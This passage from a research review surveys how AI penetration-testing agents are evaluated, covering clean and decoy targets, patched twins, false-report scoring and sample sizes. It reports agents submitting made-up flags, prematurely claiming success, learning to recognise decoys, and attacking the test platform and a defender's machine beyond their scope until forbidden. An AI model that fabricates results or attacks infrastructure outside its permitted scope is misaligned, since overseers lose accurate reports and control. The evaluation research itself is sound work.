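Six of the seven models tested did worse on these mixes than on single flaws, and the seventh, DeepSeek-R1, scored zero on both. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.412 on single flaws and 0.263 on the mixes. Liu and colleagues blame the benign hosts and give a task called BN_4 as an example. Several models could exploit one of its flaws in isolation, but none could exploit it in BN_4, where Liu and colleagues describe it as blended with benign hosts. But according to the paper's appendix, BN_4 has three flawed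 services, and the BN tasks have no benign ones.

The failures on BN_4 must therefore have another cause. One possibility is the budget, since agents had 80 steps for a single flaw but only 150 for a mix of three. PACEbench allows a fairer comparison between the tasks BN_1 and BK, which have the same three flaws, because BK only adds two sound services, Gitea and WordPress. A consistent difference in results between these tasks would be evidence that sound services matter, but the paper doesn't discuss the pair.

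Many of the models also submitted flags they had made up, which the automatic checker rejected without lowering their scores.

Every mix has at least one flaw, so the existence guarantee still holds for the network as a whole, and a report of no flaws is never correct. An agent that rules out Gitea and WordPress in B1 can infer that the remaining service has the flaw.

In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) more systematically varied the number of services without known flaws. Each of the 510 hosts in their benchmark, TermiBench, has one vulnerable service and 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 services without known flaws. They chose the latter at random from 14 applications common on the internet. The agent starts with only a range of network addresses and succeeds if it obtains a shell, which lets it run commands on the host.

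They tested agents on 230 of the hosts and counted a host as a success if any of five attempts worked. TermiAgent is their own agent, and VulnBot is an earlier one.

| Agent and model | No sound services | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| TermiAgent, GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
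| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

Services without flaws had no consistent effect on TermiAgent's performance. With Qwen3-30B, it did better on hosts that ran more of these services, though it is hard to see why extra services would help. Mai and colleagues picked the hosts for most columns at random, so some columns may contain easier flaws.

They conclude that VulnBot struggled on busy hosts, because 21 of its 27 successes across four models were on hosts with four services or fewer. But the test also had more of these hosts than busier ones. VulnBot's success rate still fell from 4.0% on these hosts to 1.5% on hosts with six or eight services, though this drop is based on very few successes.

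A further experiment suggests that sound services may do harm mainly by filling an agent's memory with irrelevant findings. TermiAgent normally shows the model only the notes relevant to its next step. When Mai and colleagues showed Qwen3-30B all the notes instead, it lost 79 of its 118 successes, and the largest loss was on hosts with eight services. None of these results measures false reports, because only getting a shell counts as success and every host has a way in.

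### Clean targets and patched twins

*Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) included five targets with nothing to find. Its agent, running GPT-5.5, received the old and new compiled versions of a program from Ubuntu and had to work out which vulnerability the update had fixed, without web access or any description of the update.

Twenty of the updates were security repairs, and the other five were negative controls. In two controls, the old and new programs were identical. The other three were maintenance updates, which changed 727 functions in WebP and 303 in OpenJPEG, both image libraries, and 20 in the compression library zlib. The agent answered "unknown" for all five.

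The maintenance updates were the real test because they contained many changes from which the agent could invent a vulnerability, while the identical programs contained none. The result is encouraging, but three non-trivial controls are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

"Unknown" is also an ambiguous answer. The agent gave it for a real security update to libarchive, a library for compressed files. It had found the right functions, but its tests had shown no difference in behaviour, so it answered cautiously. An agent that answered "unknown" whenever it was unsure would pass every control without ever judging a program sound. Tests should therefore offer separate answers for "no flaw found" and "can't tell".

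Patched twins allow a closer comparison because the two copies differ only in the repair. If an agent reports the same flaw in both, its report doesn't depend on whether the flaw is present. But a tester first has to check that the repair works.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, V8 (used in Chrome) and SpiderMonkey (used in Firefox). For each flaw, the researchers built a vulnerable copy and a fixed copy, then tested each copy several times with an input known to trigger the flaw. They kept the flaw only if the input triggered it on the vulnerable copy and never on the fixed one. They also built a third copy from the latest version of the software, which includes all later repairs.

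This check shows that the repair stops one input, but the fixed copy may still have closely related bugs. In one kernel task, an agent's input triggered the intended flaw in the vulnerable copy but also crashed the fixed copy through a related bug. The latest copy handled the input safely. A grader that required the fixed copy not to crash would have rejected a correct answer.

Such a rule rejected 204 of the 464 successes that Lee and colleagues confirmed. Some of these rejections had more mundane causes, such as a fixed copy that stopped with a harmless error. The researchers instead had a language model compare the evidence from all three copies. Measured against their manual review, 99.1% of the successes the model credited were real, and it credited 97.2% of the real ones.

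Testing the latest copy also exposed flaws that nobody had planted. Because the developers have already repaired the known flaw in that copy, an input that crashes it may have triggered a different one. Lee and colleagues' workflow revealed two previously unknown flaws in V8 and one in SpiderMonkey that turned out to be a duplicate. One of the V8 flaws let an attacker escape a sandbox meant to contain memory corruption, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. A tester who assumed the latest version was clean would have recorded this discovery as a false positive.

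### False leads

Another way to measure false reports is to give an agent a suspicion and ask whether the suspicion is correct. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws, but DARPA also gave credit for real ones already in the code.

Competitors could also score by classifying a code scanner's alerts as true or false positives, according to *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) by the finalist Trail of Bits. A correct classification earned one point, an input that proved a flaw earned two, and a correct repair earned five, according to a recap by lkmidas (2025). Scoring also included an accuracy multiplier. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains that a team could lower a rival's multiplier by finding an input that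 defeated the rival's repair.

The contest therefore rewarded systems for rejecting false reports, though less than for finding or repairing flaws. A system's success rate on this task is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the reports were false. *Our Key Achievements*, by FuzzingBrain, another finalist, gives a rate above 80%. That would be impressive if half the reports were false, but if four in five were true, a system could reach 80% by accepting everything. At least some were true, since AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, an archived challenge, includes a report marked as correct, which concerns systemd, a core component of many Linux systems.

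*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) uses false leads that arise in ordinary work. Scanners raise an alert when a project contains a component with a known vulnerability, even if the project never uses the faulty part. The benchmark has 75 cases from popular open-source projects, and in each one the agent has to decide whether the vulnerability affects the project. Experts judged that it did in 22 cases and did not in 53 (70.7%). In 38 of those 53, the project had no way to reach the vulnerable code.

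| Tool or agent | Affected projects it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 76.3% |
| OSV-Scanner, a conventional scanner | 77.3% | 27.4% |
| Trivy, a conventional scanner | 59.1% | 26.0% |

Flagging every project would have been correct 29.3% of the time, slightly more often than either scanner. The AI agents did much better. On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about two of the 53 unaffected projects, and Opus 4.6 about six. Opus 4.6 often treated projects that couldn't reach the faulty code as vulnerable. The cases came from proposed code changes that mentioned a known vulnerability, so the overall share of false scanner alerts could be different.

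*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, reports much worse results on code designed to mislead. AWS built a set of 14,822 samples called Deception Benchmark. About half of the scored samples are vulnerable and half are safe. A safe sample might pass a user's input to a database, but in a way that prevents an injection attack. Models judged each sample in a single pass, without tools. AWS tried asking for a verdict directly and also for proof of an exploit.

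| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof required | Flaws missed, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

None of the 12 models got both its false alarm rate and its miss rate below 10% with either prompt. Asking for proof reduced false alarms but made every model miss more flaws. For Opus 5, this was mostly due to a higher threshold for reporting flaws, since its ability to tell flawed code from safe code (d′) fell only slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.6. GPT-5.4 got better at telling them apart, with d′ rising from 1.3 to 1.7.

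GPT-5.5 flagged 87.8% of AWS's safe code samples but only about 4% of the unaffected projects in VEX-Bench. Much of the gap probably comes from how the designers chose the samples. AWS discarded samples that a leading model easily judged correctly, so its error rates describe unusually hard cases. The VEX-Bench agents could also search a whole project and read about the vulnerability. AWS doubts that extra rounds of checking would solve the problem, because a working exploit can confirm a flaw but nothing comparable confirms that code is safe. The VEX-Bench results suggest that tools help, at least when an agent has a specific claim to check.

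In another 2,707 of the scored samples, the code is the same but the deployment differs. A network rule might block the attack in one deployment and allow it in another. AWS found that models did even worse on these, because they flagged the code and ignored the rule.

### Ranges that change during the run

A tester can also start with a flawed network and let defenders repair it while the agent attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and AI agents as the defenders. Their attacks on networks of 6 and 30 hosts each lasted an hour.

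| Defence | Flags captured, 6-host network | Flags captured, 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single host made little difference, because the attacker could go around it. On the small network, for example, the attacker used the same flaw on a second web server. Defenders that covered every host stopped the attack completely. On the small network, they finished their initial repairs within 15 minutes. With no defence, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. For most of the hour, the attacker was probably facing a network without its planned weaknesses.

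Some of these defences would be unacceptable on a working network. On the 30-host network, the defenders set firewalls to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. One defender locked itself out. Blocking all traffic makes a server secure but useless, so a fair test should check that legitimate users can still connect. The AI Cyber Challenge similarly required repairs to leave the software's normal functions working.

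Two exercises without a time limit show why an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that no route remains. One network of about 15 hosts imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker took control of it after about 48 hours of work over five sessions. Against an Opus 4.6 defender with a 30-minute head start, the attacker took no hosts in almost seven hours. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block.

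That defender had left default passwords on two internal applications, and its firewall rules would have disappeared after a restart. The attacker never got far enough to exploit either mistake. With a smaller model as the defender, the attacker again took no hosts, in less than five hours. But this defender had put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing. The network's existing strong passwords seem to have held off the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues already knew that the same network could fall to a longer attack.

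On the other network, which imitated a company, the defender changed the passwords for the whole domain but kept the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found the defender's commands in its records and read a new administrator password from them.

Even if defenders block every route an attacker tries, other routes may exist. A tester who wants to know when the correct answer has changed to "no way in" should rerun the known attacks after each repair, though unknown attacks may still work.

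Removing the intended route can also lead attackers to target the test infrastructure. When the attackers were stuck, they targeted the platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defender's machine, until the researchers prohibited this in the instructions. In one run, the attacker found the defender's prompt and administrator passwords for the whole network on a machine that the attacker and defender shared. A range with no solution therefore needs stronger isolation.

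### Why a clean label is always provisional

A working exploit proves that a target is flawed, but failed attacks, however many, can't rule out a flaw. Even a mathematical proof that a program has no memory errors would not cover a weak password or incorrect file permissions. "Clean" can therefore only mean that nobody has found an exploitable weakness within a stated scope, after a stated amount of searching.

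Suppose 20 of 100 fully patched candidates still have an exploitable flaw. A scan catches ten of the flaws, experts catch seven more, and the testers discard those 17 targets. They label the other 83 clean, although three of them (3.6%) are flawed. If experts tend to overlook the same flaws as scanners, more flawed targets will be labeled clean.

These errors mostly hurt the best agents. An agent that finds all three hidden flaws and makes one false claim elsewhere will appear to have made four false claims, while an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score on the same targets.

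The following procedure can't remove such errors, but it should make them less common and easier to correct.

1. Define the scope. Record the software version, its settings, the logins the agent receives, the attacks that count and the budget. A server that is clean for an outsider may not be clean for an employee.
2. Repair the target. Install all security updates and replace default passwords. For a patched twin, apply only the one repair, confirm that the original exploit now fails repeatedly, and check that normal functions still work.
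3. Scan it with several tools that look for different kinds of flaw, and investigate every alert.
4. Have experts attack it, with at least as much time and access as the agent will have. Mix in some targets with known flaws and don't reveal which are which. The experts' success on the known flaws then gives a rough estimate of how many they miss.
5. Put a random secret on every target, including the clean ones. If an agent returns the secret from a clean target, the target probably wasn't clean.
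6. Review every credible report after the test. If an exploit works within the scope, relabel the target as flawed and rescore all the agents, including those that reported nothing.

The last step needs a rule for disputes that no exploit can settle. AWS has several reviewers check each label independently and moves a sample to an unscored pool if they can't agree. This keeps doubtful labels out of the score, and a human check of 100 random samples found no errors. But excluding disputed samples also removes some of the ambiguous cases that a security team would face in practice.

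Expert judgement alone is not always consistent. In VEX-Bench, five annotators first labelled the same 15 cases and reached an agreement score of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed their differences and labelled the rest separately, and reviewers confirmed 88.3% of those labels without changes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a project's code and default settings don't fully show how people deploy it.

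Relabelling corrects a target's label only when somebody reports a flaw. If every agent misses the flaw, the target keeps its clean label and each null report on it counts as correct. Testers should therefore run stronger agents on old clean targets from time to time. They should also check for newly published vulnerabilities, since researchers keep finding flaws in a version of WordPress after testers have stored a copy of it.

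Hidden flaws interfere less with tests that use patched twins. An unrelated flaw will usually be in both copies, so a report of it can't be mistaken for evidence that the agent noticed the repair. The tester can compare how often the agent reports the planted flaw in each copy. But only wholly clean targets can show whether an agent can finish a search and correctly report that it found nothing.

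### Decoys that agents learn to recognise

Decoys lose their value if agents can identify them without doing any security work. In PACEbench, an agent could learn to skip Gitea and WordPress, since both are always secure. It could also go by software version, because the secure services run the latest versions and the others have vulnerabilities published between 2021 and 2024. Checking version numbers is reasonable on a real network, but it would miss a new flaw or an insecure setting in up-to-date software.

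More elaborate decoys can also share a recognizable pattern. The RedHerring decoys, for example, hide dangerous-looking code behind arithmetic with an enormous fixed number. An agent trained on many of them might learn to ignore any code with such a number. Its test scores would improve, but it would miss a real flaw near similar arithmetic.

The best protection is to put the same features in both flawed and sound targets. A designer could include WordPress in both vulnerable and repaired versions, and give some flawed services recent version numbers. AWS's samples go further by using identical code in different deployments, so an agent can't tell from the code alone whether a target is flawed. A wholly clean network should also have the same realistic files, user accounts and secrets as a flawed one, or an agent may recognise it as a control.

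Secrecy also helps. AWS publishes its samples without the labels and mixes in 5,127 samples that don't count towards the score, so a developer can't easily train a model on the answers or tell which samples count. This protection may weaken if developers can submit many sets of predictions and learn from the scores.

Testers can check for giveaways before using a set of targets. They could show a model only superficial details, such as service names, version numbers and file sizes, and ask it to guess which targets are flawed. If it does clearly better than chance, an agent could also use those details to find the flawed targets, and the testers should change the targets until the model no longer does better than chance.

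## Scoring mixed test sets and applying the results to real networks

Testers with matched flawed and sound targets can also measure how the existence guarantee itself changes an agent's behaviour. This requires two versions of each target and two versions of the instructions.

### The four-cell experiment

The testers first run the agent on each flawed target and its patched copy, sometimes telling it that a flaw exists and sometimes that one may or may not exist.

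| | "This target contains at least one exploitable weakness" | "This target may or may not contain an exploitable weakness" |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable copy | True promise, as in most tests | Like a real target that happens to be weak |
| Repaired copy | False promise, as in a broken test | Like a real target that is clean |

The scaffold, tools, budget, hints and permitted ways to finish stay the same in all four cells. Each run starts with an empty memory, because an agent that remembered an earlier search would have a head start and might notice that some promises are false. Runs with a false promise also need strong isolation, as does any test without a solution.

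The two cells with the vulnerable copy show how much the promise helps the agent find flaws, and the two with the repaired copy show how much it adds to false reports and wasted time. Suppose the promise raises finds from 50% to 60% and false reports from 10% to 30%. Testers who used only vulnerable targets would see the increase in finds but not the increase in false reports.

The open wording resembles the threat model of Mai and colleagues, in which a host's services "may or may not contain exploitable vulnerabilities", although every host in their benchmark had one. But mentioning that a target might be clean could discourage an agent. A third prompt that only asks the agent to test the target would show whether the agent treats an ordinary request more like a promise or an open question. Testers should also avoid hinting at the result they expect. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*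 (2026) reports that such hints in a prompt spoiled a pilot experiment on one of the checking steps in an attacking agent.

No published study appears to have run all four cells with AI agents on a cyber range. Alexopoulos and colleagues varied both the code and the claim about it, but their models could only read files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on real and already repaired bugs with several sets of instructions, but each bug report described a specific fault in ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues varied decoys and a warning about them, but the code always had a real flaw.

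The closest design is Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' experiment on professional attackers, which varied both the decoys and the warning about them. Conference slides by Ferguson-Walter (2021) confirm that the groups labeled "informed" in the paper were the ones that received the warning. But every network had real weaknesses, so the experiment couldn't test how people behave when there is nothing to find.

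### What to record

| Measure | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Finds | The time of each working exploit, and whether it fails on the repaired copy |
| False reports | Every claim that reviewers can't confirm, on either copy |
| Stopping | When the run ended, and whether the agent, the budget or a fault ended it |
| Repeated probes | Actions that repeat an earlier one, and whether anything had changed in between |
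| Null reports | Whether the log supports the agent's account of what it checked |

The time at which agents find each flaw helps explain why promising that a flaw exists raises success. If agents with and without the promise find flaws at the same rate until those without it start giving up, the promise worked by making agents more persistent. If agents with the promise are ahead from the first hour, it also changed how they searched.

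Testers can easily misread why a run ended. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one server with three weak services. Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of the Claude Sonnet 4 runs, which Erdem counted as refusals in an earlier draft. In 52 runs, a small Qwen model declared the attack complete before it had exploited every service. In 23 runs, GPT-4o-mini reached its 25-step limit. All of these count as failures, but only the Qwen runs ended because the model stopped too soon.

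Erdem's scaffold also prompted models to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed in one phase of the attack too long. Such prompts are a reasonable way to get more successes, but an experiment on persistence should leave them out because they hide the behaviour being measured.

Chen and colleagues defined success in ATOBench by three conditions: the agent obtained evidence, it reported the flaw, and the log supported its report. These conditions are also useful for judging reports, because they separate an agent that found proof but failed to report it from one that claimed a flaw without proof. Two AI judges, who couldn't see the model or the experimental condition, agreed on 416 of 450 reports. An adjudicator settled the rest, and a human expert audited them all. Judges of null reports could likewise be kept from seeing whether the agent had received a promise.

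Null reports need this scrutiny because a careful system can still be wrong. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes runs in which a scaffold called NeuroSploit scheduled 245 agents against a practice website that contains an SQL injection, yet reported no confirmed findings. NeuroSploit's rules required a repeatable difference between the site's normal response and its response to an attack, and the runs ended before any agent had produced one. The runs showed that no claim had met the standard of proof, which is much weaker than showing that the site had no flaw.

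### When a claim is worth making

Suppose a true claim earns V points, a false one costs L points, and saying nothing earns zero. If the agent believes its claim is true with probability p, the expected score for making it is

pV − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (V + L). If a true claim earns one point, the threshold depends on the penalty for a false one as follows.

| Cost of a false claim | Belief needed before a claim pays |
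|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |

The top row describes most capture-the-flag tests, where guessing always raises the expected score. Testers can choose L to match the real cost of a false report. If a true report is worth $1,000 to a company and a false one wastes $250 of an engineer's time, the agent should report anything it thinks is more than 20% likely to be real. A volunteer who maintains free software and already receives too many reports might want a much higher threshold.

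The agent also has to know the rule to adjust its threshold, so the instructions should state the same points in all four cells.

Credit for correct null reports also discourages guessing. Suppose a correct claim earns V points, a false claim loses L points, and a null report earns N points on a clean target and nothing on a flawed one. A claim then has the higher expected score only when p, the probability that it is correct, is greater than (L + N) / (V + L + N). If V, L and N are each one point, the credit raises this threshold from 50% to 67%.

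The drawback is that an agent could then earn points by writing null reports without searching. If half the targets are clean, that agent would average half a point per target. An agent that found 20% of the flaws and made false claims on 30% of the clean targets would average only 0.3 points, assuming it wrote null reports on the rest. Testers can reduce this problem by giving credit for a null report only when the log shows an adequate search. The log is needed because a null report isn't "self-certifying", the term *CWE-bench* (2026) uses for a successful attack.

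A promise that the target has at least one flaw can make a claim worthwhile without any new evidence. Suppose an agent thinks one suspected flaw has a 30% chance of being real, and there is an independent 20% chance that the target has some other flaw. If the threshold for making a claim is 50%, the agent should not make one. If the testers then promise at least one flaw, the chance that the suspected flaw is real rises to 68% (0.30 / 0.44, where 0.44 is the chance of at least one flaw before the promise), so the agent should make the claim.

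An agent that is wrongly told a target has a flaw, and then falsely reports one, may be making a reasonable mistake because it trusted its instructions. Its behaviour on clean targets when nobody has promised a flaw is more useful for predicting false reports on real networks.

### Scoring an open-ended search

This rule works for individual claims, but a real application may have dozens of flaws, and an agent may report some of them twice. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score such reports.

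Experts write a list of the target's known flaws. A language model then compares each of the agent's findings with every entry and notes all plausible matches. Finally, an algorithm selects as many of these matches as possible, using each finding and each entry at most once. Suppose finding A could match entry 1 or 2, while findings B and C could match only entry 1. If a grader matched A with entry 1, the agent would get credit for one flaw. The algorithm instead matches A with entry 2 and B with entry 1, and counts C as a duplicate, so the agent gets credit for two.

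Findings that match nothing provisionally count as false positives. Experts periodically review them, add any real flaws to the list and rescore the earlier runs. Conde and colleagues tested the matching step on 50 findings that security researchers had already classified, half of them false. The model they chose, GPT 5.4 Mini, made about one mistake per 50 findings, usually by treating a true finding as a duplicate.

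They then tried the protocol on three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 60, 28 and 20 known flaws. The last one came from an XBOW challenge that normally has a single flag, so the usual scoring would have ignored most of the flaws an agent could find. The table compares three scaffolds that ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall is the share of known flaws that the agent found.

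| Scaffold | Share of reports that were true (precision) | Recall compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81% | Same |
| PentAGI | 70% | 2 points lower |
| Strix | 95% | 19 points lower |

Conde and colleagues also merged the findings from three runs of each system, since companies often test the same application repeatedly. Merging nearly doubled recall for Strix, which remained fairly precise. PentAGI accumulated so many false positives that, on a measure that gives extra weight to precision, its merged score fell below its single-run average.

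Every target had at least 20 flaws, and the prompt asked the agents to "find and exploit all vulnerabilities in the target system", which implies that there are some. These precision figures therefore may not carry over to targets with few flaws. Suppose an agent makes seven false reports on any application of a certain size. If it finds 30 of 60 flaws, 81% of its reports are true, but if it finds one of two, only 12.5% are true.

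On a clean target, recall is undefined because there are no flaws to divide by. Precision is zero if the agent reports anything and undefined if it reports nothing. Testers who add clean targets to this protocol should therefore publish the share of clean targets on which the agent made any false report, and the average number of false reports per clean target. They should publish both figures for merged runs too, because repeated searches of a clean target can only add false reports.

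### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true false alarm rate is F, the chance that it makes no false reports in n independent runs on clean targets is (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs without a false report | 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
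| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that raises no false alarms on five controls, as in Patch2Vuln, could therefore still have a false alarm rate as high as 45%. The last row matters most for agents that examine code one function at a time, because flaws are rarest at that level.

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on one target tend to have similar results. The agent in *PenForge* (2026) attacked each of 40 vulnerable targets five times and succeeded in 20.5% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 68% of the targets. Instead, it succeeded repeatedly on 12 targets (30%) and never on the other 28.

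Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per target and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical results. For PenForge, ρ is about 0.6 if the 12 targets were equally easy. Its 200 attempts are then worth about 60 independent ones for estimating the agent's general success rate. False reports probably cluster too, because an agent that mistakes a harmless feature for a flaw may do so every time it sees that feature. A tester with the budget for 59 clean runs should therefore, if possible, run the agent once on each of 59 different targets.

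Erdem's study has the opposite balance, with 100 runs per model on one target. This gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when a model succeeds around half the time. But that margin applies only to the model's success rate on that target, not on others.

Comparing two cells takes even more runs. By a standard calculation, testers need about 390 independent runs per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in finds from 50% to 60%. Detecting a rise in false reports from 10% to 30% takes about 62 per cell. Using the same targets in every cell reduces these numbers, because differences in target difficulty largely cancel out. Targets that all agents solve, or that no agent solves, add almost nothing to the comparison.

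Small experiments can be badly misleading. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a small model attacked a web service once without decoys and once with each of two kinds of decoy protection. It succeeded both times with decoys, but without them it kept trying the wrong addresses until its three minutes ran out. One run per condition is too few to show that decoys help attackers, and *Optional Traps* rightly doesn't treat the runs as a comparison.

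Ten runs are better but still leave a lot to chance. In *Perry* (2025), a Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacker stole data in 2 of 10 runs without deception and in none of the 10 runs with each of three kinds of deception. Even if one of those defences had no effect, both successes would fall in the undefended group about 24% of the time. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* had five runs per cell in its main factorial experiment, so it says only that it detected no interaction between two design choices, which doesn't show that there was none.

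### From a test score to real targets

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of vulnerable test targets with a promise and 50% without one, and that one real target in five has a flaw of similar difficulty. These numbers are only illustrative. The expected share of real targets on which the agent finds a flaw is then

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

The agent's success rate drops from the headline 60% to 10% on real targets, mostly because many of those targets have no flaw to find. If the agent kept its 60% success rate on flawed targets without being promised that a flaw exists, it would succeed on 12% of all real targets. Losing the promise lowers that to 10%.

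The same calculation needs a false alarm rate. If the agent makes a false report on 10% of clean targets, then 100 real targets produce 10 true reports and 8 false ones. If the company reuses the test prompt, falsely assuring the agent that every target has a flaw, the rates from the four-cell example give 12 true reports and 24 false ones. The two extra true reports come with 16 extra false ones, which is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true report is more than eight times the harm of a false one.

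The yield also depends on whether the targets are single hosts or whole networks. If only 1% of targets were weak, the yield in the example would be 0.5%. Testers should therefore publish success and false alarm rates separately, so that users can combine them with a base rate for their own systems.

Success on weak targets may also fail to transfer, because agents often get more help with test targets than with real ones. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 networks in which an attacker has to break into three machines in a row. They gave agents three levels of information about the same networks.

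| Information | Full attacks completed by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 15.4% |
| Also the network's layout | 20.1% |
| Also the services, their known flaws and any required logins | 55.7% |

Whether 55.7% or 15.4% is the better starting point depends on what a real attacker would know. The gap between the two figures is much larger than the effect of the promise in the illustration. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also partly reflect the model's memory of public vulnerabilities.

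Their selection process also strengthened the existence guarantee. They assembled 1,840 candidate networks from flaws that agents had already exploited separately, and kept only those on which an agent with detailed guidance could complete the whole attack. The other 692 had a vulnerable machine at every stage but no demonstrated route through all three. Kimi K3 succeeded on 55.7% of the networks that were kept. If it had failed on all the rejected ones, its success rate across all the candidates would have been about 35%. Some of the rejected networks were probably solvable, since a second model completed 12 of the 150 it retried. Even so, a real network can have several exploitable machines and no workable path between them.

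Network size also affects performance. As Jiang and colleagues added ordinary machines, increasing the visible network from about 7 machines to 50, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2% and its typical number of tool calls rose by 70%. A fixed budget that is more than enough on a small range could be too small on a company's network.

### What the promise means for estimates of risk

Planted tests can overstate how often an agent would succeed against real systems. For example, one of the risk thresholds in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concerns an automated attack on a corporate network that is "fully patched" and uses multi-factor logins. Meta tests for this with capture-the-flag challenges and internal exploit tasks, which it acknowledges don't measure performance in a full corporate environment. A model could do well on challenges that have a solution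 and still be unable to attack a network whose owner has repaired every known flaw.

A test that overstates a model's ability can still be useful when the aim is to rule out a danger. If a model fails even after testers have told it that a flaw exists, given it hints and removed the defenders, it is less likely to succeed without that help. Testers with this aim should therefore keep telling the model that a flaw exists and make the conditions as favourable to it as they can.

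A promise alone doesn't guarantee an upper bound, though. Liu and colleagues point out that longer budgets, better tools or prompts designed for a particular system might raise success on their ranges, while refusals and technical faults might lower it. A model might also do worse with a promise, for example if it followed a plausible false lead and stopped looking. Testers who want an upper bound should run both prompts and use the higher result.

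A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can search many targets cheaply. Lin and colleagues put the cost of one version of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. If a search took ten hours and succeeded on 10% of targets, an attacker who didn't care which organisation they broke into would pay about $1,800 for each success.

Attackers can also tolerate more false leads. The eight-to-one threshold from the earlier example might rule out a false promise for a company that pays an engineer to check each report, but an attacker whose false leads take only a little computing time might accept one. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra as the claim threshold to model an attacker who suspects that a host is a decoy and can move to another.

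Misses are also worse for defenders than for attackers. Suppose a network has five flaws, any one of which lets an intruder in, and an agent independently finds each one half the time. Running the agent once gives an attacker a 97% chance of finding at least one flaw, but gives a defender only a 3% chance of finding all five.

Defenders have advantages that this comparison leaves out. They can search their own systems repeatedly without setting off alarms, and five independent runs would raise the chance of finding all five flaws to 85%. They often have the source code, and a repair to shared software can protect everyone who installs it. Attackers risk detection with each attempt, and an attacker targeting one particular bank can't make up for a failure there by attacking other companies.
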